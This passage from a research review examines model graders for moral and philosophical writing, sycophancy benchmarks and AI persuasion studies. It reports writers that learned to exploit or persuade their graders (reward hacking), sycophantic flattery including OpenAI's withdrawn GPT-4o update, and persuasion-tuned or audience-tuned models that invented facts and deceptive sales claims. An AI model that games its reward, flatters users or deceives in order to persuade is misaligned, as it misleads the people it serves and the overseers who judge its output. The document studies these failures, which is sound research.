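The first test uses 680 moral scenarios from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), each with two possible actions, neither clearly better. In one, a terminally ill mother asks her child to help her die. The model chooses an action, then faces the same choice with the options in reverse order. Training halved the share of verdicts that changed, which is a real improvement because the order of the options shouldn't affect the verdict. But the test doesn't measure whether the verdicts are right, since a model that always refused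 to help the mother would never change its verdict, even if refusing were wrong.

Consistency is also not always desirable. Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues argue in *Position: Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent* that a model may be inconsistent when it has a moral or contextual reason and makes that reason clear. The order of the options is not such a reason, so the objection doesn't apply to this test.

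The next three rows come from the ELEPHANT benchmark (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which measures how far models flatter people who ask for advice. The question about siding with both parties uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and where readers agreed that the poster was not. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's point of view. A model counts as morally sycophantic when it tells both narrators that they did nothing wrong. *ELEPHANT* reports an average of 48% across eleven models, with a range of 15% to 68%. The DeepMind model started near that average, and training hardly changed its score.

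Some of these failures may come from the rewritten posts rather than the models. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week student project, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If a rewrite leaves out what the narrator did wrong, a model can reasonably answer that they did nothing wrong. Restricting the test to faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 points. The DeepMind team used the same posts before and after training, so the lack of change in the rate is more reliable than the rate itself. Still, a test with this many distorted stories is less likely to detect a modest improvement.

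Training made the model's advice much more direct, which the benchmark scores as good. A philosopher might disagree, since hedging is appropriate when the evidence is mixed, though not when somebody needs a clear answer. Cheng and colleagues themselves say that the right behaviour depends on context and leave the ideal open. The drop in hedging also matches what the reward had encouraged in the essays.

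The model also became slightly more likely to accept the user's framing, taking a questionable assumption in the question for granted. In one of the benchmark's examples, a person describes their girlfriend as a psycho. A model that accepts the framing sympathises with how hard the relationship must be, while a better answer asks what she has done.

The rise from 5.2% to 7.5% is weak evidence on its own because the model scored its own answers, so training changed both the answers and the scorer. The team therefore had the 31-billion-parameter model, which stayed fixed, score the same answers. Its scores also showed acceptance rising, from 54.3% to 58.6%, and confirmed the drop in indirectness, from 11.2% to 0.6%. The direction of the change is therefore fairly well supported, but the actual acceptance rate is uncertain, because the two scorers' estimates for the untrained model differ by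 a factor of about ten and nobody checked either scorer against human readers in this experiment.

The last test is *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025), a set of 709 mostly Western fables with five possible morals each. In one, a crane pulls a bone from a wolf's throat, and the wolf says that getting its head back out should be reward enough for the crane. The right moral is to expect no reward for serving the wicked. After training, the model's accuracy fell by 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.8).

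De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues call this the only one of their benchmarks with unambiguous moral correctness. That seems too generous, because identifying the moral that an old author attached to a story is closer to reading comprehension than to moral judgment. A reader can understand the lesson and think it is wrong. Marcuzzo and colleagues had to replace a moral or one of the wrong options in 152 of the fables, and they warn that models have probably seen many of the stories before. They also found that adding one example to the prompt raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points, more than training had lowered it. The drop after training could reflect worse moral understanding, or it could reflect the mild general damage that training on something unrelated can cause.

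### What examples in the prompt could do

The two right-hand columns of the table show that four randomly chosen examples reduced the share of changed verdicts more than training did, and almost eliminated indirect advice. Four random examples are unlikely to have improved the model's moral reasoning, so a model can apparently become more consistent and direct without reasoning any better.

Selected examples also reduced moral sycophancy to 26.8%, which training had failed to do. But with these examples the model called 32 of 587 easy moral cases irresolvable, compared with 5 before training and 3 after it. It also accepted the user's framing far more often, though the untrained model scored this itself and no fixed scorer checked it.

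De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that decisiveness and acceptance of the user's framing go together, because a model that has learned to deliver a verdict needs premises, and those already in the question are the easiest to use. They have not tested whether the two rise together during training. The training prompts may also have contributed to the model's acceptance of the framing. Every prompt presented a dilemma with no way out and told the writer to resolve it strictly within an assigned theory. The model would have had to disobey its instructions to question the set-up, so it practiced accepting the terms it was given on all 780 prompts.

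### Changing the dilemmas and the masking

The team also trained two variations of the model. One used dilemmas written by a model instead of the ones from novels, and the other let the reward shape the private reasoning as well as the essay.

The model trained on invented dilemmas and the model trained without masking both kept the gain in consistency, but they were more sycophantic than the main run, by 4.6 and 3.7 points respectively. The model trained on invented dilemmas reproduced 69% of the main run's changes in style, and those changes were nearly as large as in the main run. So the new style didn't come from the novels of Victor Hugo or Jane Austen, and more likely came from the reward. The novels do seem to have made the advice more direct, because the model trained without them gave indirect advice 5.6 points more often.

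In the main run, which used masking, the private reasoning shrank from 392 to 265 words while the essays grew, and the two shared fewer words. The team warns that the justification a reader sees may be drifting away from the reasoning that led to the verdict. This is a particular problem in philosophy, where readers are supposed to judge the justification. Without masking, the reasoning grew by 47% and the essays by only 17%. The model recovered 2.1 of the 3.1 points lost on the fables in the main run, although it did not reason for longer on them. But it also accepted users' framings more often than in the main run, by 5.8 points on its own scoring and 6.6 on the larger model's, so the extra reasoning apparently did not lead it to question what it was told.

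The confidence intervals understate the uncertainty in these comparisons because they cover variation between test questions but not between training runs, and the team trained each version only once. Another run of the same version might differ by several points. The most reliable finding is that the model became more consistent without becoming less sycophantic, since this happened in all three runs.

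### Is it sophistry?

Sophistry, as defined earlier, is unsound argument that persuades its audience. This experiment gives little evidence that the trained essays were persuasive or unsound. Their only audience was a small model that could not decide between the arguments in a third of the pairs it was tested on, and no person read them. Nobody checked whether the essays' inferences were valid or their premises true, before or after training, and frequent use of "must" does not make an essay unsound.

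The closest thing to evidence that the essays became worse philosophy is that the writer used "because" and "even if" less often. These words often introduce a reason or admit a difficulty, and the grader was told to check whether an essay rebutted likely counter-arguments. The essays would be worse if the writer gave fewer reasons and conceded less, but it may have given the same reasons in different words. Someone would have to read the essays to find out.

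The results don't establish reward hacking either, since that would require the essays' real quality to stay flat or fall, and the team didn't measure it. The three benchmarks are a poor substitute because they contain no essays, and the writer's arguments may have improved in ways that a multiple-choice question about a fable wouldn't reveal. For the same reason, the paper's evidence that the model's moral judgment didn't improve is weaker than its evidence about style.

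It is fairer to say that the writer learned an authoritative tone because its grader rewarded that tone. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues worry that the method could be used to produce persuasive rationalizations for a verdict chosen in advance, since the writer learned to argue for any of five theories in the same confident voice. They have not released the trained models.

The team would have needed philosophers to read the essays to find out whether they had become sophistical. The team acknowledges that, without a run against a fixed grader, nobody can say whether the new style comes from self-grading or from rewarding argument quality in general. Self-grading seems likely to make things worse, because a model may favour essays that sound like its own. But the crowd workers' ratings suggest that people reading quickly also like a clear, forceful claim, so another grader might well have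 rewarded the same style.

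## Model graders on philosophical critiques

The DeepMind team tested the grader of its moral essays against crowd workers' ratings of arguments a sentence or two long. Testing whether a model can follow a philosophical argument and notice where it fails requires longer arguments, rated by people who have worked through them. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected such arguments and ratings in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*.

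Their dataset is now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). It pairs short texts that defend a position with critiques of them, on subjects such as ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Raters score the critique rather than the position, because the team believes arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. The paper's version had 951 critiques of 442 positions. Many of the positions came from books, magazines and blogs, and 41 came from volunteers' philosophy coursework.

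Models wrote 478 of the critiques. To get many of these, the team had models write a large pool of critiques and had its best model graders score them all. It then chose by hand from those the graders disagreed on most, along with some they had scored highly, rightly or wrongly. The selected critiques are therefore harder for model graders than a random sample would be.

### Seven scores for each critique

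A short critique took a rater 5 to 15 minutes. Emery Cooper, the paper's first author, rated 946 of the 951, and five other people rated smaller shares. Apart from some early ratings, they could not see where a critique came from, though they say that a model's writing was often obvious. They gave each critique seven scores between 0 and 1:

- *centrality*: how much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false
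- *strength*: how far the critique refutes those claims
- *correctness*: what proportion of the critique is true
- *clarity*: how precisely a careful reader can pin down what it means
- *dead weight*: how much of the text contributes nothing to the argument
- *single issue*: whether it sticks to one objection
- *overall*: how good it is, all things considered

The overall score starts as centrality multiplied by strength. A critique that attacks half of what the position depends on (0.5) and mostly refutes that half (0.8) gets 0.4, meaning a reader who had fully accepted the position should now be 40% less confident in it. Raters then adjust for insight, errors and clutter. Good writing might raise a 0.5 to 0.6, and a perfect refutation written in confused prose might get only 0.5.

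This differs from the weighted sums in the medical studies because the scores are multiplied. A critique that refutes nothing has a strength of zero, so it scores zero however clear its definitions are. Padding a critique with bad arguments doesn't help either, because they lower correctness without raising strength. The rubric also gives no strength for appeals to authority, so a rater who followed it would give no credit for the claims of broad consensus that Reedi's debaters learned to make.

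### Where the raters disagreed

Four raters independently scored the same 52 critiques, and two more scored some of them, to test how much the scores depended on the rater. The raters then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their disagreements. They were told to change a score only because of an argument, not just because others had scored differently.

The team measured disagreement as an average error across the scores, with the overall score counting for half. The raters' errors against the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5, the best model at the time, had an error of 0.169.

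Most of the raters' disagreements were about what a position or critique meant, or how much detail a refutation needs. In one case they had opposite views about whether the critique's conclusion was true but largely agreed on how strong its argument was. After the discussion, three large disagreements remained. One concerned a position that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique's objection is that it is odd to call someone whose government removed their legs at birth unfree to walk, but not someone born without legs. The four raters gave the critique 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78 because they differed on how convincing they found this comparison.

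Another concerned a proposal that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Its overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters disagreed about whether anyone proposing this would already have considered that right.

The agreement is good for philosophy, but the raters are a small group of colleagues who wrote the rubric or worked closely with those who did. Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have disagreed more about whose intuitions count. Most of the dataset relies on Cooper's ratings alone, and her first scores on the 52 critiques differed from the final average by 0.123. After she rechecked them before the discussion, the difference fell to 0.077. A model's apparent mistake may therefore sometimes result from a rater's hasty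 scoring, especially if the model's score is close to the rater's.

### How well models ranked the critiques

The main test compares pairs of critiques of the same position. If a model puts them in the same order as Cooper did, the loss is zero. If it reverses them, the loss is the difference between her two scores, so reversing critiques she scored 0.9 and 0.2 gives a loss of 0.7, while reversing critiques she scored 0.45 and 0.43 gives a loss of 0.02. If the model ties them, the loss is half the difference. The team averages these losses over the pairs for each position and then over 255 positions.

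GPT-5 had the lowest error, 0.080, compared with 0.090 for Claude Opus 4.1, 0.146 for GPT-4o and 0.173 for random scores. Random scoring should produce half the maximum possible error, so reversing every pair would give an error of about 0.35. GPT-5's error was therefore about 23% of the maximum.

Some of the graders from earlier experiments did much worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which graded the mathematics in Kenton's study, had an error of 0.135 with private reasoning and 0.146 without it, or roughly 40% of the possible loss. A compressed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, the strong grader in the medical study, had an error of 0.131. Both were useful when a question had a definite answer or a rubric listed what to look for, but on philosophical critiques their errors were closer to what guessing would produce than to GPT-5's.

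Even the better models tended to get the absolute scores wrong. The average critique scored a little over 0.3, and only a few frontier models had a lower squared error than a grader that gave every critique that average. Scoring every draft too high by the same amount is harmless under GRPO, but it matters if a developer keeps every draft above some fixed score.

Extra reasoning time barely helped. The team tested ten models or pairs of models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. Thinking lowered the error in six cases, raised it in three and made no difference in one. Opus 4.1 improved from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, from 0.098 to 0.112. These differences are small next to the margins of error, about 0.02 for each model. The team's best guess is that developers train this reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming,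 and that it does not carry over to grading philosophical critiques.

However, the standard prompt told every model to think step by step, so models without thinking mode could still reason in their visible answers. The result shows that longer private reasoning added little, but not that reasoning is useless for grading.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One of Claude Opus 4's largest mistakes shows what a bad grade looks like from the inside. The position concerns a famous question in ethics, whether claims about what *is* the case can ever prove a claim about what *ought* to be. The text says they can and gives this argument, with names from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels:

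1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.
2. Whatever she believes is true.
3. So Bertie ought, morally, to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises. According to the text, both premises are purely descriptive because one is about what a person believes and the other is that her beliefs are true.

One critique includes the mistaken reply that premise 1 already contains an "ought". The word appears there only as part of what Aunt Dahlia believes. Premise 1 reports only that she holds this belief, so it would be true even if she were wrong and Bertie had no duty to marry anyone.

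A better critique attacks premise 2. If all Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then whenever she believes that somebody ought to do something, they ought to do it. That is a moral claim, and the argument doesn't work without it. A philosopher could object that premise 2 has no moral consequences until we know that she has moral beliefs, so three near-perfect scores may be slightly too high. But that objection would not make the attack on premise 1 succeed.

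| Score | Raters on the premise 1 critique | Opus 4 on the premise 1 critique | Raters on the premise 2 critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00–0.10 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.00–0.20 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Dead weight | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Single issue | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Overall | 0.00–0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95–1.00 |

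Opus 4 agreed with the raters on the four of the seven scores that don't require knowing whether the objection works. The premise 1 critique is clear, brief and focused, and it attacks the right thing but gives the wrong reason.

The model's written reasoning correctly summarised the argument and noted that premise 1 describes what someone believes. The error began when it assessed strength. It described the premise as "grammatically descriptive" but added that it "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content", and from then on it treated a report of a moral belief as a moral claim. It supported this by calling the move a well-known fallacy, which appeals to common knowledge instead of checking this argument.

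Opus 4 judged the critique's statement about premise 1 to be correct because "the belief described contains an ought-statement". The belief does contain one, but the critique's point holds only if the premise itself makes a claim about what ought to happen. By the end, Opus 4 was praising the critique as insightful for spotting the hidden "ought". GPT-4o-mini made the same kind of mistake in the medical study when it accepted a related idea in place of the one the criterion named.

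The model could have caught the error by checking whether premise 1 would still be true if Bertie had no such duty, or by looking for the "ought" in premise 2, which it never examined after the opening summary. Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without thinking very much. With worked examples in the prompt, the model reasoned more thoroughly and avoided some of these failures.

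The raters' correctness scores are a bit odd. The critique is right that the argument is valid, and the raters evidently accept its claim that the argument fails to get from "is" to "ought". Yet two of them gave the critique 0.00, which the rubric reserves for critiques in which every statement is wrong, and the third gave it 0.20. This doesn't change the verdict on the critique, but it shows that the detailed scores are less precise than their two decimal places suggest.

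### Newer models, and a new way of scoring them

The paper is dated September 2025, but its preprint came out only in July 2026, and newer models have since replaced every one at the top of its ranking. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger version from August 2026, with 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. Most of the team now works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

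According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the published score is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. It replaces the ranking error. The team estimates that a perfect grader would score about 85 because the experts' own ratings are noisy. The best models were still well below that in August, and the team loosely expects scores to start levelling off near the ceiling in about a year.

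Claude Opus 5 leads the team's combined index with 73.6, but critiques make up only 60% of that index. The rest comes from a test of whether a model's probabilities and preferences are logically consistent and a set of decision-theory questions, on which the best models are already close to perfect.

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, an August 2026 post about training a grader on these ratings, gives newer figures for the ranking error. Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.0501 when it reasoned before scoring and 0.0651 when it scored immediately. Opus 4's error in the original paper was 0.099. The dataset had changed in between, so this comparison is only approximate, but the improvement looks real. Reasoning also made a bigger difference than in the 2025 tests, probably because the alternative here was no written reasoning at all.

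Developers in 2026 can therefore use much better philosophy graders than GPT-4o-mini. But a reinforcement-learning run may need hundreds of thousands of grades, and getting them all from the best available model is expensive, which is one reason to train a smaller grader.

### Training a grader on the ratings

The post's team started with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model that does moderately well on the dataset without training. Its ranking error was 0.0997 with reasoning and 0.1082 without, so skipping the reasoning would lose little accuracy. The team asked the model for a single digit from 0 to 9 and averaged the digits, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If the model gives 60% to an 8 and 40% to a 3, the score is 6.0. This takes one step of computation, and the same critique always gets the same score.

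The team then trained the model to match the experts' ratings. The training target was a small bell curve centred on the expert's score, which penalized large errors much more than small ones. It also stopped the model from matching a middle rating by splitting its probability between the two extremes.

The team repeated the experiment with five different splits of the data into training and test critiques, and the trained grader beat the untrained one on the test critiques every time. It closed about half the gap between the untrained grader and Opus 4.8, and often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. On one split, the team later trained the grader for twelve passes through the data instead of three. Its error was 0.1106 before training, 0.0758 after three passes, and 0.0532 after twelve, even though the longer run used 262 critiques instead of 343.

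Most of the gain came from bad critiques. In one set of test critiques, the team picked out those that the experts had rated at 0.1 or lower:

| Worthless critiques | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or more before training | Scored 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained grader was too generous to both groups, but it gave top marks to about 17 of the 58 model-written critiques and only about 4 of the 42 written by people. It may have treated the fluent, confident style of model writing as a sign of quality. Another possible reason is that the team added some critiques because model graders overrated them, so the worthless critiques in the dataset were partly selected for their ability to fool a model. The team thinks this effect is fairly weak because it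 did not choose the critiques to fool Qwen 3.6-27B in particular.

### Paraphrases and Mandarin

The original paper warns that a critique's style could reveal the correct grade, because critiques by models are disproportionately weak and the team's own long critiques are almost always strong. A grader could therefore learn to recognise who wrote a critique instead of judging its quality.

To test whether the trained grader had simply memorised wording, the post's team had it score rewritten versions of the test critiques. It kept its advantage over the untrained grader, so it hadn't. Both graders also gave the rewritten critiques almost the same ratings as the originals.

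The untrained grader overrated worthless critiques, and its scores stayed stable when the critiques were reworded. The cause must therefore have been something other than their exact wording, perhaps the confident tone or the objection itself. The critique of Aunt Dahlia's premise 1 makes the same mistake however it is worded, and a grader that can't detect the mistake will give every paraphrase a high score.

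The test has the same limitation for the trained grader. The team acknowledges that a superficial cue may also survive paraphrasing. Length probably does, and so would any tendency of models to raise a particular kind of objection. A harder test would reverse the usual pairing by putting good objections in a chatbot's style and bad ones in the style of the team's own long critiques.

The results in Mandarin were less clear. Translated critiques generally got scores similar to the originals, with more variation, but the trained grader did worse than the untrained one in two of the five data splits. The team suspects it stopped training too early. In the split with twelve training passes, the error on Mandarin critiques fell from 0.0980 before training to 0.0547, almost as low as in English. If that held for the other four splits, it would be good evidence that the grader had learned something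 beyond English prose style.

### How many top-scoring drafts would be sound

A developer who uses a grader to choose the best drafts needs to know how many of the chosen drafts are sound. That depends on the grader's mistakes and on how often the writer produces a sound draft in the first place. Suppose every draft is either sound or worthless. Then:

*sound share of top-scoring drafts = (s × h) ÷ (s × h + (1 − s) × w)*

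Here *s* is the share of all drafts that are sound, *h* is the share of sound drafts that score 0.9 or more, and *w* is the share of worthless drafts that score 0.9 or more. The post gives *w* as 29% for model-written critiques under the untrained grader. It doesn't give *s* or *h*, so the values used here, 5% for *s* and 80% for *h*, are assumptions.

Out of 1,000 drafts, 50 are sound, and 40 of those score 0.9 or more. About 276 of the 950 worthless drafts also score 0.9 or more. Only 40 of the roughly 316 top-scoring drafts are therefore sound, or about 13%, compared with 5% if drafts were picked at random.

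The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If 20% of drafts were sound, about 41% of the top scorers would be, so the same grader is much more useful with a better writer. If the grader were fooled as rarely as it was by human-written critiques (10%) and the other original assumptions held, the share would be about 30%.

The 29% may also be too high for ordinary drafts, because the worthless critiques were partly chosen to be overrated. But the drafts came from models that were not being trained against this grader, and *w* would probably rise during such training, much as the share of undeserved credit did under GPT-4o-mini in the medical study.

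With groups of sixteen drafts, as in GRPO, 44% of groups would contain no sound draft if only 5% of drafts are sound. On average, four or five worthless drafts per group would get top scores, compared with less than one sound draft. The update would then mostly train the writer to produce more worthless drafts.

The trained grader gave none of the 58 worthless model-written critiques a top score. If it never gave such critiques top scores, every top-scoring draft would be sound, but the sample is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. At that rate, with the other assumptions unchanged, only about 46% of top-scoring drafts would be sound. The trained grader may also give top scores to fewer good critiques than the assumed 80%.

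### Training a writer against such a grader

The post's team sees its grader as a step towards a reward model for philosophical reasoning, and says the natural next step is to train models against it. The team expects reward hacking to be "a major challenge", because there are probably many ways to exploit the grader's weaknesses without reasoning better.

As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested trained models on the dataset in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, but only to check whether training them to avoid risk had side effects. They report that conceptual reasoning was largely unchanged.

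The closest evidence comes from general instructions, such as requests for essays or advice. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained graders in nearly the same way as the philosophy team. They used Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, had them give a score from 0 to 9 in a single step, and averaged the digits, weighted by their probabilities. They trained the graders on about 164,000 examples scored by GPT-OSS-120B, which also supplied the reference score.

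On a fixed set of test answers, the best of these graders agreed closely with the reference model (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The team then trained three small writers against the graders. Most of the writers eventually reached the maximum training score, while their scores from the reference model rose at first and then fell. Larger graders delayed the fall but did not prevent it. Giving a grader a rubric written by the reference model for each request raised its agreement to 0.90, but the writer still learned to exploit it.

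The philosophy grader learned from far fewer examples, though they came from careful human raters instead of a model. Its ranking error was low on critiques that weren't written to please it, but that is weak evidence of how well it would rank critiques from a writer trained to please it.

Liu and colleagues also tried graders that reasoned before giving a score. The writers learned to persuade these graders to give high marks instead of doing what the user asked. The team discovered this by reading the outputs. The scores had not revealed it, because the persuasion also worked on the reference model, so the writers' reference scores kept rising along with their training scores. One of the writers also scored very well on a public writing benchmark with GPT-4.1 as its judge.

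A team that trained a writer against the philosophy grader therefore could not rely only on a stronger model, even one as good as Opus 4.8, for its reference score. Cooper and colleagues report that a model can rate a new critique fairly accurately if its prompt includes the rubric and three rated critiques of the same position, but they don't describe testing this on critiques from a writer trained to score well. The people who rated the dataset could test this by rating such critiques themselves. At 5 to 15 minutes each, 200 critiques would take one rater about 17 to 50 hours.

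## Training on people's opinions and approval

The raters of Cooper's critiques judged how far an argument *ought* to lower a reader's confidence. Several teams have instead rewarded models for how people actually react, which is easier. An argument can change a reader's mind, please the reader, or strike the reader as good, and each can happen without the others. Someone who opposes euthanasia may admire a careful argument for it and still oppose it. Another person may accept a policy after talking to a stranger they found tiresome, and a third may enjoy being agreed with without changing their mind.

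### A reward model built on changed minds

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, built a grader whose only standard was whether people changed their minds. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a political position. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The team measured persuasion by comparing participants' average agreement afterwards with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

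The team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict, from the conversation so far, how much the person's opinion would move. In later experiments, the persuading model drafted 12 or 20 replies at every turn, and the software sent the one that this grader predicted would have the largest effect. This is the best-of-*n* method from Gao's study, and it doesn't change the persuading model's weights. The experiments therefore show the effect of selecting for persuasion, which is probably smaller than the effect of training for it.

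Selection raised persuasion by 2.32 points on two open Llama models, with 8 and 405 billion parameters. The smaller model rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average. The team suggests that their replies are more uniform, so the grader has less to choose between.

The team also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This added 0.26 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

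### More claims and more errors

Another version of GPT-4o, with web search, rated the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of 198 messages. When the grader chose the Llama models' replies, the share of accurate claims fell by 2.22 percentage points, or about one more inaccurate claim in every 45. Imitating persuasive conversations had not made the models more persuasive, but it raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points.

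A loss of 2.22 points is small, and the study found larger losses from other sources. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. The March version was also less accurate when the team told it to concentrate on facts and evidence, with 62% of its claims accurate compared with 78% under other instructions.

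That instruction was also the most persuasive of the eight tested. It moved opinions by 10.60 points, while telling a model to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.34. Storytelling and appeals to moral values, which earlier research had recommended, were less persuasive than facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that models persuade people through the density of their claims, meaning the number of checkable statements they fit into a conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Differences in density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all conditions.

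Claim density explains less of the grader's own effect. Selection added 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models' output, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. Either the extra claims were unusually effective, or the grader had mostly learned to recognise something else that changes minds.

The errors seem to be a by-product of making more claims, not the reason people were persuaded. Across all the conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the team accounted for the total number of claims. Telling the largest Llama model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive either, but this is weaker evidence because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 points.

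A grader that rewards changed minds can therefore lead a model to write false claims even if it gives them the same credit as true ones.

### Against champion debaters

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, compared newer models with people who persuade for a living or for sport. Its four experiments involved 6,923 people and models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models had no training in persuasion, only an instruction to lead with information.

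The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, all semifinalists or better at a major international competition. They chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and spent about eight paid hours on research. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved them by 4.6 points more. Then 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the model and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They came closer, but the models still led by 4.1 points.

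Normally a model replied in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the team gave the models the same delays and message lengths as the debaters, the models lost their lead and only tied with the coached group. Their claims per conversation also fell from about 37 to about 12. Confident wording doesn't seem to explain the lead, since the models used fewer intensifying words than the humans.

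The team also measured accuracy, which varied widely between models. Some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Across 13 conditions, the total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. These are correlations between a small number of averages, but the listeners' own reports are consistent with them. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up.

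Most of the persuasion was also temporary. The team contacted people again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversation for most of the attitude experiments. Among those who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The 2025 reward model was trained on opinions people reported right after a conversation, so some of the changes in opinion it rewarded would not have lasted.

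### Simulated shoppers, voters and followers

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the responses of a simulated audience. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign speeches for real congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each one, GPT-4o-mini chose between two drafts while playing each of twenty characters, some of them from films, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou trained the models to imitate the draft that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the audience's written comments.

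The instructions told the writer to stay faithful to the product description, the candidate's biography or the article. GPT-4o then checked the results. For speeches and posts, it looked for any figure that wasn't in the source, and for sales pitches it looked for unfair or deceptive selling. The table gives the results of the second version:

| Task and writer | Wins against the untrained model | Texts flagged before training | Texts flagged after training |
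|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, and the trained model's post put the number at 80. In another, a sales pitch described a watch case as silicone, though the product description never mentioned silicone.

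The abstract reports these changes in relative terms, which makes them sound much larger. It says that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The 14.0% is Llama's rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in a test set of 1,024. The 188.6% rise in social media disinformation is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, which is large in absolute terms too. But Llama's posts became more faithful while winning more often.

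The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the characters only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, the trained models still won more often, and their misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still increased, but invented figures in their campaign speeches did not increase on average. The test for invented figures is crude, because it flags true figures taken from outside the source and misses false statements that contain no numbers.

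Some of the gain carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product description to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Only 38 people made these comparisons, so the evidence is weaker than the number of comparisons suggests.

Neither the simulated shoppers nor the human ones saw the original product information, so they could not have known that it never mentioned silicone. Similarly, the grader in Wen's reading task could not know whether a quotation was real. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise invented details because they can check them against what they already know. But their experiment based its reward only on the choice between two drafts, with no penalty for inventing a small detail that made a product sound better.

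### The update OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

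OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and weights each one. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial when tested separately, together weakened the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The company says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses".

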